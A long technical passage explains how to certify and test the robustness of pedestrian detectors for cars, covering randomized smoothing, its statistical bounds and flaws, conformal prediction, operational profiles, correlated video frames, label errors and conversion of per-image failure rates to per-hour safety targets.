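The noise ε shifts every pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label. If p_A is above one half, g returns the same label for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

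R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ that RoMA uses. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 3.1 for 99.9%. The formula requires no knowledge of how f works, so it also applies to a supplier's network that can't be inspected.

### Why a vote limits every attack

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and an attack δ moves the centre of that cloud. Suppose we know only that f labels a share p_A of the original cloud "pedestrian". The worst case is then the arrangement of labels for which the shift most reduces the share labelled "pedestrian".

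The shift takes the most probability from images on the side of the cloud facing away from δ. In the worst case, f therefore labels everything on that side "pedestrian", up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and everything beyond it "background". This boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer. The probability of "pedestrian" falls to

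Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the worst-case arrangement of the labels, the probability of "pedestrian" stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With any other arrangement, the probability falls by no more than this.

The toy classifier from the first section has such a flat boundary. It adds or subtracts 3,072 brightness values, and the total for the pedestrian image is 963. If σ is 9.24 steps, the standard deviation of the uniform noise used there, the total has a standard deviation of 512 and p_A is 97%. The radius is then 9.24 × 1.88 = 17.4 steps. Spread evenly over all the values, this is 0.31 steps per value, exactly the change an attacker needs to overcome the margin. A p_A of 97% therefore guarantees the classification against every attack, but only for changes about thirty times smaller per value than the noise.

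Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, because the decision boundary could be flat. Real networks have curved boundaries, so g usually withstands perturbations larger than the certified radius.

### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent label.
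2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get this label.
3. Calculate p_L, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) lower bound on p_A at confidence 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If p_L is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise, abstain.

If every copy in step 2 gets the same label, p_L is α^(1/n). This gives the largest radius that each sample size can certify:

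| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p_L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

The raw estimate in every row is 100%, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. A tester who used the raw estimate instead of the bound would certify that no change to the image could alter the label, even one that replaced the pedestrian with an empty road. When some copies disagree, the raw estimate still overstates robustness, but by less. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the raw estimate gives a radius of 2.33σ and the bound gives 1.98σ.

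The algorithm also understates robustness in two ways. Even if f gave the same label to every possible image, 100,000 samples could certify no more than 3.81σ, and ten times as many would add only about half a σ. The algorithm also assumes that the runner-up label gets all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues' full formula uses the runner-up's own probability p_B:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

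If "pedestrian" has a probability of 60% and no other label has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the shortcut only 0.25σ.

### What α means for one image and for a test set

With α = 0.001, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius for a given image, so it may issue up to ten false certificates on average across the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The actual number is probably lower, since g usually withstands larger perturbations than the formula guarantees, but a tester can't tell which certificates are false.

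Cohen and colleagues report "approximate" certified accuracy, the share of test images that the algorithm labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The approximation is good for a large test set. With 10,000 images, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at most 21 certificates are false, which would make the reported share at most about 0.2 percentage points too high. If a regulator wants 99.9% confidence that every certificate is right, an α of 0.0000001 per image is enough by the union bound, and it lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

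α covers only the random noise and not the choice of test images. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images and report a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. The 95% lower bound for images of this kind in general is about 45%. For the pedestrian detector, an α of 0.001 is also ten times the acceptance limit, so a tester can't simply count every certified image as a success.

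### The car has to run the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may mislabel an image well inside the certified radius, or even the undisturbed image. A manufacturer that certifies g but installs f to save computing time can overstate robustness by any amount.

Running g in the car is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph from 100 noisy copies, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in that time. A certificate needs far more copies and took 110 seconds. With few copies, the vote may also be too close to determine the class, in which case their prediction algorithm abstains. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

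An attacker can cause abstentions on purpose. A change just inside the certified radius may leave "pedestrian" with barely more than half the votes. The smoothed classifier g still returns the right label, but a finite number of noisy copies will often fail to establish it, so the classifier abstains. If the car doesn't brake when this happens, the tester has to count each abstention as a miss.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy because the network has to recognise images through heavy noise. The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius. They scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 is about 64 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The last column converts each radius into an equal change to all 150,528 values of a photograph.

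| Radius | σ | Correct without attack | Correct and certified | Equal change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66 steps |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 steps |

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels show the same object and their noise averages out. The certified radius can therefore grow with the resolution. But an attack that changes every pixel value by a fixed amount also has a larger L2 norm in a larger image, so the guarantee per value improves little.

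None of these radii covers bad weather. Fog that raises every value of such a photograph by 51 steps moves it a Euclidean distance of about 78, which is 26 times the largest radius in the table. The smoothed classifier may well classify foggy photographs correctly, but the certificate is not evidence that it will.

### Object detectors

A vote between labels doesn't work directly for an object detector, because the number and position of its boxes change from one noisy copy to the next. One solution is to reduce the detector's output to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it reports a pedestrian in the area where the car would have to brake. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers this answer because it applies to any function of the image. If the lower bound on the probability of "yes" is 97.7%, no change shorter than 2σ can turn the smoothed answer into "no".

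To certify whole boxes, Ping-yeh Chiang, Michael Curry and colleagues proposed median smoothing in 2020. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate. Under an attack of length R, that median stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the coordinate's distribution without the attack. For an attack of length σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If they put the left edge of a pedestrian's box at pixels 410 and 416, the attacked edge stays between those pixels. The tester again has to use confidence bounds on the percentiles, since the raw sample values could make this range too narrow.

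The software must also match the boxes across copies, so that each median refers to a single object. If noise makes one box disappear, the remaining boxes may be matched wrongly and the guaranteed range widens. Strong noise probably harms detectors more than classifiers, because a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels.

### Cheaper certificates that remain true bounds

Randomized smoothing usually takes 100,000 samples per image. Confidence sequences reduce that number while keeping the probability of a false certificate at or below α. In Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiments, a betting-based confidence sequence needed an average of about 2,200 samples at a radius of 1.25 and 2,100 at a radius of 2. The method only decides whether an image can be certified at one radius chosen in advance, which is enough for a regulator who sets a minimum radius.

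A tester can also draw fewer samples and accept a smaller certified radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) measures this reduction on Cohen and colleagues' networks. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.501 with 10,000 samples, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. Across all noise levels, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. The confidence level is the same, so certificates from fewer samples understate robustness more but don't overstate it more often.

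Seferis and colleagues' version of the algorithm has a small flaw, because it chooses the label and calculates the bound from the same samples. When two labels are almost tied, either could come first by chance, so the probability of a false certificate can reach nearly 2α. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm prevents this by first choosing the label from a separate set of samples.

They also derive a formula for how much larger the radius would be with more samples:

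average radius with n samples ≈ (1 − 1.64 × z/√n) × average radius with unlimited samples

For α = 0.001, z is 3.09. The formula relies on the normal approximation and on most images having a p_A above 80%. A tester can use it to decide whether more samples are worth the extra computation. Seferis and colleagues also suggest testing with as few as 100 samples and extrapolating, but the extrapolated radius is a forecast, so it doesn't belong in a certificate.

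### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid running the network on noisy images at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the undisturbed image and calculate how its internal features change with each pixel.
2. Treat these features as a linear function of the noise, and approximate the resulting label scores by a normal distribution.
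3. Replace this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the chosen label has the highest probability. Insert the exact binomial lower bound on this share into Cohen and colleagues' radius formula.

The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it was up to 494 times faster.

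Lin and colleagues describe the result as a statistically sound certificate, but the bound applies to the Dirichlet distribution, not to the network. Their main theorem bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one from step 2, provided the scores vary little. It doesn't bound the error from treating the network as linear, which could be large when σ is 0.5, or 128 steps per value. The method subtracts no margin for either error, and taking more samples only describes the approximation more precisely.

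The paper's own results suggest that the method greatly overstates robustness. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 84.1%. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 0.8% of the test images at this radius, while the new method certifies 81.1%. The allowance for sampling error is too small to explain the difference, because with 100,000 samples the exact lower bound on p_A is less than half a percentage point below the observed share. If both figures describe the same network, as the paper implies, counting its predictions on noisy samples contradicts the certificates for about 80% of the images. Even at a radius of zero, ordinary smoothing gets only 8.4% of the labels right, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the new method reports 85.4%. Training the network on noisy images, the usual remedy, raises the share that ordinary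 smoothing certifies at a radius of 0.5 to 41.4%.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly give up the guarantee for individual images. Their proxy for the certificate adds noise to an image once, runs the network and accepts the image if its label's score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the ordinary certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and check how often the proxy accepts images that fail the certificate.

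The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future images and possible calibration sets. An attacker who stays within the radius can make the proxy approve a changed label for at most 5% of images on average, but the rate for a particular threshold may be higher. Because the calibration certificates can also be wrong, Zargarbashi and colleagues put the limit at 5.1% in their experiments.

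On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, 56.11% of images passed the proxy test and 70.06% passed the ordinary certification test. Certifying with the proxy took one run of the network instead of 1,950, but choosing the label still took 50. If the tester ran the ordinary test on images that failed the proxy test, the total share that passed either test rose to 72.35%, at an average of 829 runs per image. The additional 2.29 percentage points are images that would have failed the ordinary test.

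The 5% limit applies to all images, not just the approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of images, nearly 9% of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The errors may also cluster, so if 3% of images show pedestrians in dark clothing, an attacker might get a wrong label approved for every one of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for rare classes and that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching those in use. They recommend the proxy for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as monitoring or deciding when to run the expensive certificate. A 5% error rate is far above the pedestrian detector's acceptance limit, so the proxy alone can't justify approving the detector.

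### Rounding errors and faulty random numbers

Like the proofs of formal verifiers, Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic. It relies on overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around two similar images, so that the votes on one image's copies also give information about the votes on the other's. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the set of possible results depends on the original value. The last digits can therefore reveal which image a noisy copy came from. Over thousands of pixel values, two clouds that overlap in theory may have almost no noisy copies in common.

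Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploited this with a one-pixel classifier that returns 1 if the computer finds that

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. They set a to 210/255 and σ to 0.5. When the pixel value was a, practically every noisy copy passed the test, and a Hoeffding bound from 100,000 samples certified a radius of 1.26. The exact bound would have given 1.9. But when the pixel was black, only 46% of the copies passed, so the smoothed label was 0. The black pixel is only 0.82 away from a, well inside the certified radius.

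Voráček and Hein also built a classifier for CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two, that gets a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could use this classifier on them and an ordinary network on all other images. They compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

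Sound and unsound certificates were very similar for the ordinary networks tested, so results reported in good faith are probably not far off. The repair that makes certificates sound works for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as digital images, and requires only a source of fair coin flips. It adds almost no computation time, so a regulator has little reason to accept certificates without it.

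Researchers have found that an attacker who compromises the source of the random numbers can make randomized smoothing misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81.

Finally, the network's output for one copy must not depend on the copies before it. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million inputs, which would earn it a perfect certificate for label 0, and returns 1 for every input after that. A car's perception system often uses earlier images to track pedestrians, so a tester has to restore the system's memory to the same state before running each noisy copy.

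## From test images to operating conditions

A smoothing certificate covers one image, while the pedestrian detector's acceptance limit of 1 missed encounter in 10,000 applies to everything the car meets on city streets. To make a claim about the whole operating domain, a test team must know how often each kind of situation occurs there. It must also count its trials and failures correctly, which is harder with video than with single photographs.

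### Weighting by an operational profile

Software engineers call a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use an operational profile. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all encounters and the detector fails in a share pᵢ of them, the overall failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The detector from the first section misses 0.5 encounters in 10,000 by day and 5 in 10,000 at night. Its p is 0.5 + 4.5w per 10,000, where w is the share of encounters at night, so it meets the limit if w is at most 11.1%. Suppose the team observes 1,000 encounters in ordinary traffic and 100 of them happen at night. The detector meets the limit at the observed share of 10%, but not at the 95% upper bound of 11.7%. Even if the team knew both miss rates exactly, it would need a larger traffic survey to decide whether the detector meets the limit.

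Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combined operational profiles with tests of local robustness, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed the method further:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
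2. Estimate from recorded data what share of inputs falls into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs in each cell and measure the share that the network mislabels.
4. Multiply the two shares for each cell and add up the results.

The running example is a classifier for points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. With all cells weighted equally, the failure probability was 0.30%. With weights from the operational profile, it was 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

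The network's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.80%, nearly four times the profile-weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low error rate within cells as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the error rate on them estimates the same failure probability, so the two figures should roughly agree. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no recorded data. For these cells, the method treats the network's most frequent label as correct, so a cell where the network gives the same wrong label throughout counts as free of failures.

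The published 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, also looks too low. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published figure matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the value listed as the variance. If that value is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Nobody can test every cell for images, because splitting each of 3,072 pixel values into just two ranges would give a number of cells with 925 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in this smaller space, and test a random selection of regions around recorded images. Kinds of scenes that were never recorded get no weight in the result. The method also assumes that the recorded data follow the operational profile, which they concede may not hold, because developers usually balance their training data. If half the recorded encounters were at night, our detector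 would fail despite being good, because its estimated p would be 2.75 in 10,000 instead of 0.95 in 10,000.

### Certificates for the whole input distribution

Another approach is to sample from the inputs in use and certify a property of nearly all of them at once. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, presented such a method at the machine-learning conference ICML. It describes each image by two numbers: the network's confidence in its label, and the robustness radius that an attack or a formal verifier reports. The user then looks for a confidence level c and a radius r such that no sampled image has a confidence of at least c and a radius below r. If the sample is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

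share of images with a radius below r, among those with confidence of at least c < ε / p_min

Here ε is a probability that the user chooses, and p_min is the smallest share of images that must reach the confidence level c. The required sample size s is the smallest number that satisfies

s ≥ 2 / (ε × ln 2) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s))

apart from a term that is negligible at these sizes. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, s is 989,534. The formula contains neither the size of the network nor the number of pixels or classes, because the method only has to cover corner-shaped regions in a plane of confidence and radius. For a single pair of c and r fixed in advance, about 53,000 images would be enough to bound the probability of such a counterexample at the same ε. The rest of the sample allows the user to choose the pair after seeing the results.

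Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and compared each certificate with 10,000 separate test images. In 211 runs the test images were consistent with the certificate. The other 19 runs are about eight times as many as δ = 1% would allow, although the comparison is noisy because it relies on only about 100 test images at the highest confidence levels. In the worst case, 1.7% of the confident test images had too small a radius, when the certificate allowed 1%.

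One reason for the excess may be that the samples were not independent. The theorem requires 989,534 independent images from the distribution in use, but for CIFAR-10 the sample was about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs. Blohm and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the noisy images and the true distribution, because several of the violations came from a single split of the data.

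The certificate overstates robustness if the radius comes from an attack that missed a smaller harmful disturbance. The method also does not use the correct label, so a network that confidently misses a pedestrian can still count as robust.

A guarantee of 1% is a hundred times too weak for our purposes. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 with the same p_min would take about 127 million images. The computation might be manageable, since the largest CIFAR-10 network took about five hours for a million images on a desktop computer, but no team has 127 million independent street scenes.

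Blohm and colleagues also calculate what happens if the images in use come from a different distribution than the sample. If d is the total variation distance between the two, the guarantee weakens from ε/p_min to

(ε + d) / (p_min − d)

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 raises the guaranteed limit from 1% to 12%. At a distance of 0.005, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

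*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring robustness with a curve rather than a single average or limit. For every threshold t, the curve shows the share of inputs whose local failure probability is at most t. Suppose one pedestrian detector fails under 1% of disturbances on every image, and another fails under all disturbances on 1% of images and never on the rest. Both fail 1% of the time on average, but at t = 0.5% the curve is at 0% for the first detector and 99% for the second. Only the second always misses a particular group of pedestrians. Li and colleagues draw their inputs from a program that generates new examples of each class, so the curve is valid for real streets only if those examples are realistic.

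### A hundred frames are not a hundred trials

A test team can collect images of pedestrians quickly by filming them, but a detector mostly succeeds or fails on all frames of the same person together, as in the dark-coat example from the first section. Suppose the team has 300 clips of 100 frames each, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 30,000 frames. Treating the frames as independent trials would wrongly put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability per frame at 0.01%, which looks like a pass.

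Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 594 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 0.5%.

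| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 0.020% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of trials. Longer clips hardly help. With 1,000 frames per clip and ρ = 0.5, the 300,000 frames are equivalent to 599 independent trials, five more than before. Using ten times as many clips would increase the effective number of trials tenfold. To bring the bound back to 0.01%, the team would need about 15,100 clips of 100 frames.

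The team can't measure ρ in a test without failures, because all the results are the same. It could borrow a value from a weaker detector, but that value may be too low, and the bound would then overstate robustness. It is safer to count clips instead of frames. If 300 independent clips contain no failure, then at most 0.99% of all clips contain one, at 95% confidence. The same bound holds for the failure rate per frame, whatever ρ is.

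Clips can also depend on each other, for example if they come from the same drive or the same camera. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 images of French railway signals from 41 videos. They left at least five seconds between frames so that the same signals would not appear twice. That removes the most obvious dependence, but each video still contributes about 83 images filmed through one windscreen, mostly in similar weather. If the correlation within a video were only 0.05, the 3,414 images would give about as much information as 670 independent ones.

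### What counts as a failure

The usual rule for a correct detection, an overlap of at least 0.5, is harder to meet for distant pedestrians than for near ones. Suppose the predicted box is the right size but sits 4 pixels to one side. The overlap is 0.82 for a near pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide, but 0.43 for a distant one whose box is 10 pixels wide, so the 10-pixel detection counts as a miss even though the car could brake equally well in both cases.

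Suppose the team's 300 clips, at ten frames per second, show one pedestrian each. In 900 frames the detector's box overlaps the true one by between 0.3 and 0.5. In another 600 scattered frames it finds nothing, and in three clips it loses the pedestrian for five seconds, or 50 frames. In two of those three clips the pedestrian is still far beyond the car's stopping distance. The same recordings then give four different failure rates:

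| Definition of a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap below 0.5 in a frame | 1,650 of 30,000 frames | 5.5% |
| Overlap below 0.3 in a frame | 750 of 30,000 frames | 2.5% |
| Pedestrian lost for a second or longer | 3 of 300 clips | 1.0% |
| Lost for a second or longer while braking is urgent | 1 of 300 clips | 0.33% |

The last definition comes closest to the one in our running example. The strict overlap rule would make this detector look about sixteen times worse. But the last definition depends on the speed and brakes of a particular car, so a faster car would need a new evaluation. It also leaves less evidence, because with one failure in 300 clips, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%.

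A rule can also be too lenient. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, puts sitting people in a separate class from pedestrians. A detector tested only on KITTI's pedestrian class could overlook everyone sitting on the kerb, and the test would not count them as misses. The regulator should set the rule before the test so that the manufacturer cannot pick the most favourable row of the table afterwards.

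### Conformal prediction for detectors

Conformal prediction is a way of adding a safety margin to a detector's output and guaranteeing how often the margin is large enough. For boxes, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on n labelled objects that it has not seen in training.
2. For each object, calculate how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
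3. Sort these n numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Enlarge every future box by that many pixels on each side.

With 999 objects and α = 10%, the margin is the 900th-smallest number. If new objects come from the same distribution as the first ones, the enlarged box contains the true box with at least 90% probability. This holds for any detector and any distribution, because a new object's number is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list and so exceeds the 900th number at most 10% of the time.

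Andéol and colleagues tested this on their railway signals with three detectors and α = 10%. The enlarged boxes contained the true ones in 92% to 100% of cases, which meets the guarantee of at least 90%. But the guarantee covers only signals that the detector found, which here meant an overlap of at least 0.3. If a detector finds 55% of pedestrians, as YOLO11m did in the first section, and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, only about half of all pedestrians are inside a box. Reading the 90% as a detection rate therefore overstates robustness considerably.

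A guarantee of this kind can even make the worse detector look better. Andéol and colleagues trained a YOLOv5m network further on railway images, and it needed the smallest margins of all because it reported few boxes and placed them accurately. They then required the boxes to cover, on average, 90% of the signals in an image, including those the detector had missed. The YOLOv5m boxes now had to grow by a factor of 13, compared with about 3 for DiffusionDet, the most accurate detector. For two detectors without the additional training, no margin was large enough, because enlarging boxes can't help in an image where the detector reported none.

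The strictness of the coverage definition mattered as much as the choice of detector. DiffusionDet's boxes had to grow by a factor of 9.8 to fully cover at least three quarters of the signals in 90% of images, but by a factor of only 1.6 to cover 90% of the signals' area on average. None of these guarantees limits false alarms, so a detector that drew a single box around each entire image would satisfy them all.

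*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) treats the confidence threshold, box position and class as separate risks. In one configuration, the three measured risks were 1.9%, 4.6% and 4.6%, and the combined risk was 8.6%. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risks. For a margin at α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration objects, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the sorted list of calibration scores.

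### Why an average can hide pedestrians at night

The conformal guarantee is an average over everything the detector encounters. If a tenth of pedestrians appear at night, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night gives 90% overall. A 90% guarantee then holds even though most pedestrians at night are not fully inside their boxes.

Failure counts have the same weakness. Suppose the pedestrian detector passes the zero-miss test from the section on random trials, with no misses in 29,956 encounters. About 2,996 of those encounters happened at night, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at night is 10 in 10,000, ten times the limit. To show that the detector meets the limit at night, the team needs 29,956 night encounters without a miss.

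The same applies to children, wheelchair users or people in dark clothing, and combinations such as children at night in the rain soon become too rare to test by random sampling. If that combination makes up 1 encounter in 1,000, a random sample would need about 30 million encounters to include enough of them. The team can seek out such encounters and weight the results afterwards, but only for groups it has thought of.

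### When conditions change

An operational profile describes past driving, and future conditions may differ. Even a change of season can matter. If 5% of encounters happen at night in summer and 15% in winter, our detector's failure probability is 0.73 in 10,000 in summer and 1.18 in 10,000 in winter. It meets the limit on average over the year but not in winter, so a test recorded only in summer would overstate its winter robustness.

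Measured losses can be much larger than this. Mahin and colleagues found that the miss rate per image rose from 45% on clear daytime scenes to 64% on night images from another dataset. Weighting can correct for more driving at night if the test includes night scenes, since the team only has to change w. It can't correct for a new camera, or for a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the team recorded its data, because the test provides no failure rate for either. Conformal margins have the same limitation, and Andéol and colleagues note that long-term use will require different assumptions about the data.

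### Errors in the labels

All of these estimates assume that the test images are labelled correctly. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. The next table shows the errors in the two driving datasets, with "clear errors" given as a share of the original labels. An error is clear if the object is at least 40 pixels high and the annotators' answers give a probability of at least 80%.

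| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects without an original label | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects still without a label afterwards | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear errors: missing box | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Clear errors: badly placed box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Clear errors: wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

KITTI's first figure is high partly because it includes regions that the dataset's creators deliberately left unlabelled. But even the clear errors are hundreds of times more common than the failures our limit allows.

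*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined only KITTI's pedestrians and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Label-error detection software missed up to 66% of these errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual check of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes, changed 494 and removed 41. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars, while the corrections for pedestrians were mainly to the position of existing boxes.

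Label errors can distort the estimate in either direction. If a label marks a pedestrian where there is none, the test counts a miss even for a perfect detector. With one such label per 1,000 encounters, a perfect detector appears to fail 10 times in 10,000, and every good detector fails the test. A missing label can lower the measured miss rate, because the test can't record a miss of an unlabelled person. Unlabelled people are often small or partly hidden, and the detector probably misses them more often than others. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians and 100 of another 200 without labels. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate is 16.7%. The 100 unlabelled people it does find count as false alarms, so the missing labels also inflate the measured false-alarm rate.

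Rechecking every recorded miss and striking out those caused by bad labels is sensible, but it removes only the label errors that count against the detector. To find the errors in its favour, people have to search a random sample of the recordings for pedestrians that neither the labels nor the detector marked. Penquitt and colleagues found that the new labels changed detectors' scores but left their rankings largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but not for comparing one with an acceptance limit.

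### Errors that more data cannot cure

More test data of the same kind reduces only the error due to chance. It doesn't correct a wrong operational profile, an unsuitable definition of failure or a missing label. More frames from the same clips barely reduce even the chance error. The estimate for a subgroup improves only with data that include that subgroup, and past data can't cover conditions that have yet to appear.

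With such an error, a longer test can even do harm. Suppose a detector misses 2 encounters in 10,000, twice the limit, but the labels leave out 70% of the pedestrians it misses. The test then records an average of only 0.6 misses per 10,000 encounters. With complete labels, this detector would pass the zero-miss test 0.25% of the time, and the longer test that allows 17 misses in 255,000 encounters less than 0.01% of the time. With the incomplete labels, it passes the zero-miss test 17% of the time and the longer one about 72% of the time. The longer test more reliably passes detectors whose recorded miss rate is below the limit, as this one's is.

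## From the perception component to the vehicle on the road

Engineers usually set safety targets for a whole vehicle per hour or per mile, while perception tests measure failures per image or per encounter. To convert one into the other, a tester needs to know how the rest of the car responds to a wrong output. Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that discussing it for the network alone is misleading. The calculation has to include the car's architecture, its backup systems and how likely its parts are to fail together. He says that how to do this rigorously is an open research question.

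### From images to hours

A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the aviation figure that Levy and Perl used for emergency braking. If every wrong image counted as a dangerous failure, the detector could fail on a share of at most

10⁻⁹ / 108,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

of its images. By the rule of three, a test of that claim would take about 340,000 years of video without a single miss.

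This requirement is far too strict for isolated misses. Tracking software links detections across images and can keep track of a pedestrian through short gaps, and at 50 km/h the car moves only 46 cm between two images. Suppose a loss becomes dangerous after 15 misses in a row, or half a second. If misses were independent, a detector that misses one image in ten would lose a pedestrian for that long about once in 10 billion hours, even with a pedestrian always in view. It would meet the target with a miss rate ten trillion times the naive limit.

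Misses are not independent, though. At 30 images per second, a detector that misses 1 image in 10,000 misses about 11 an hour. The tracker bridges all of them if they are scattered, but if they come in blocks of 30, the pedestrian disappears for a second about every three hours. The rate per image is the same in both cases, so a tester who wants the hourly rate of such disappearances has to record how long each loss lasts.

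The naive conversion can also be too lenient, because a car can do something dangerous even when every image passes the test. If a box sits 10 cm too far left in one image and 10 cm too far right in the next, both count as correct detections, but together they imply a pedestrian moving sideways at 6 metres per second. A tracker can average this out, but it then reacts later to real movement.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was a tracking failure of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the test car had detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her previous path each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. A test of object detection alone would have counted many of the images from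 those seconds as successes.

It is safer to start from encounters:

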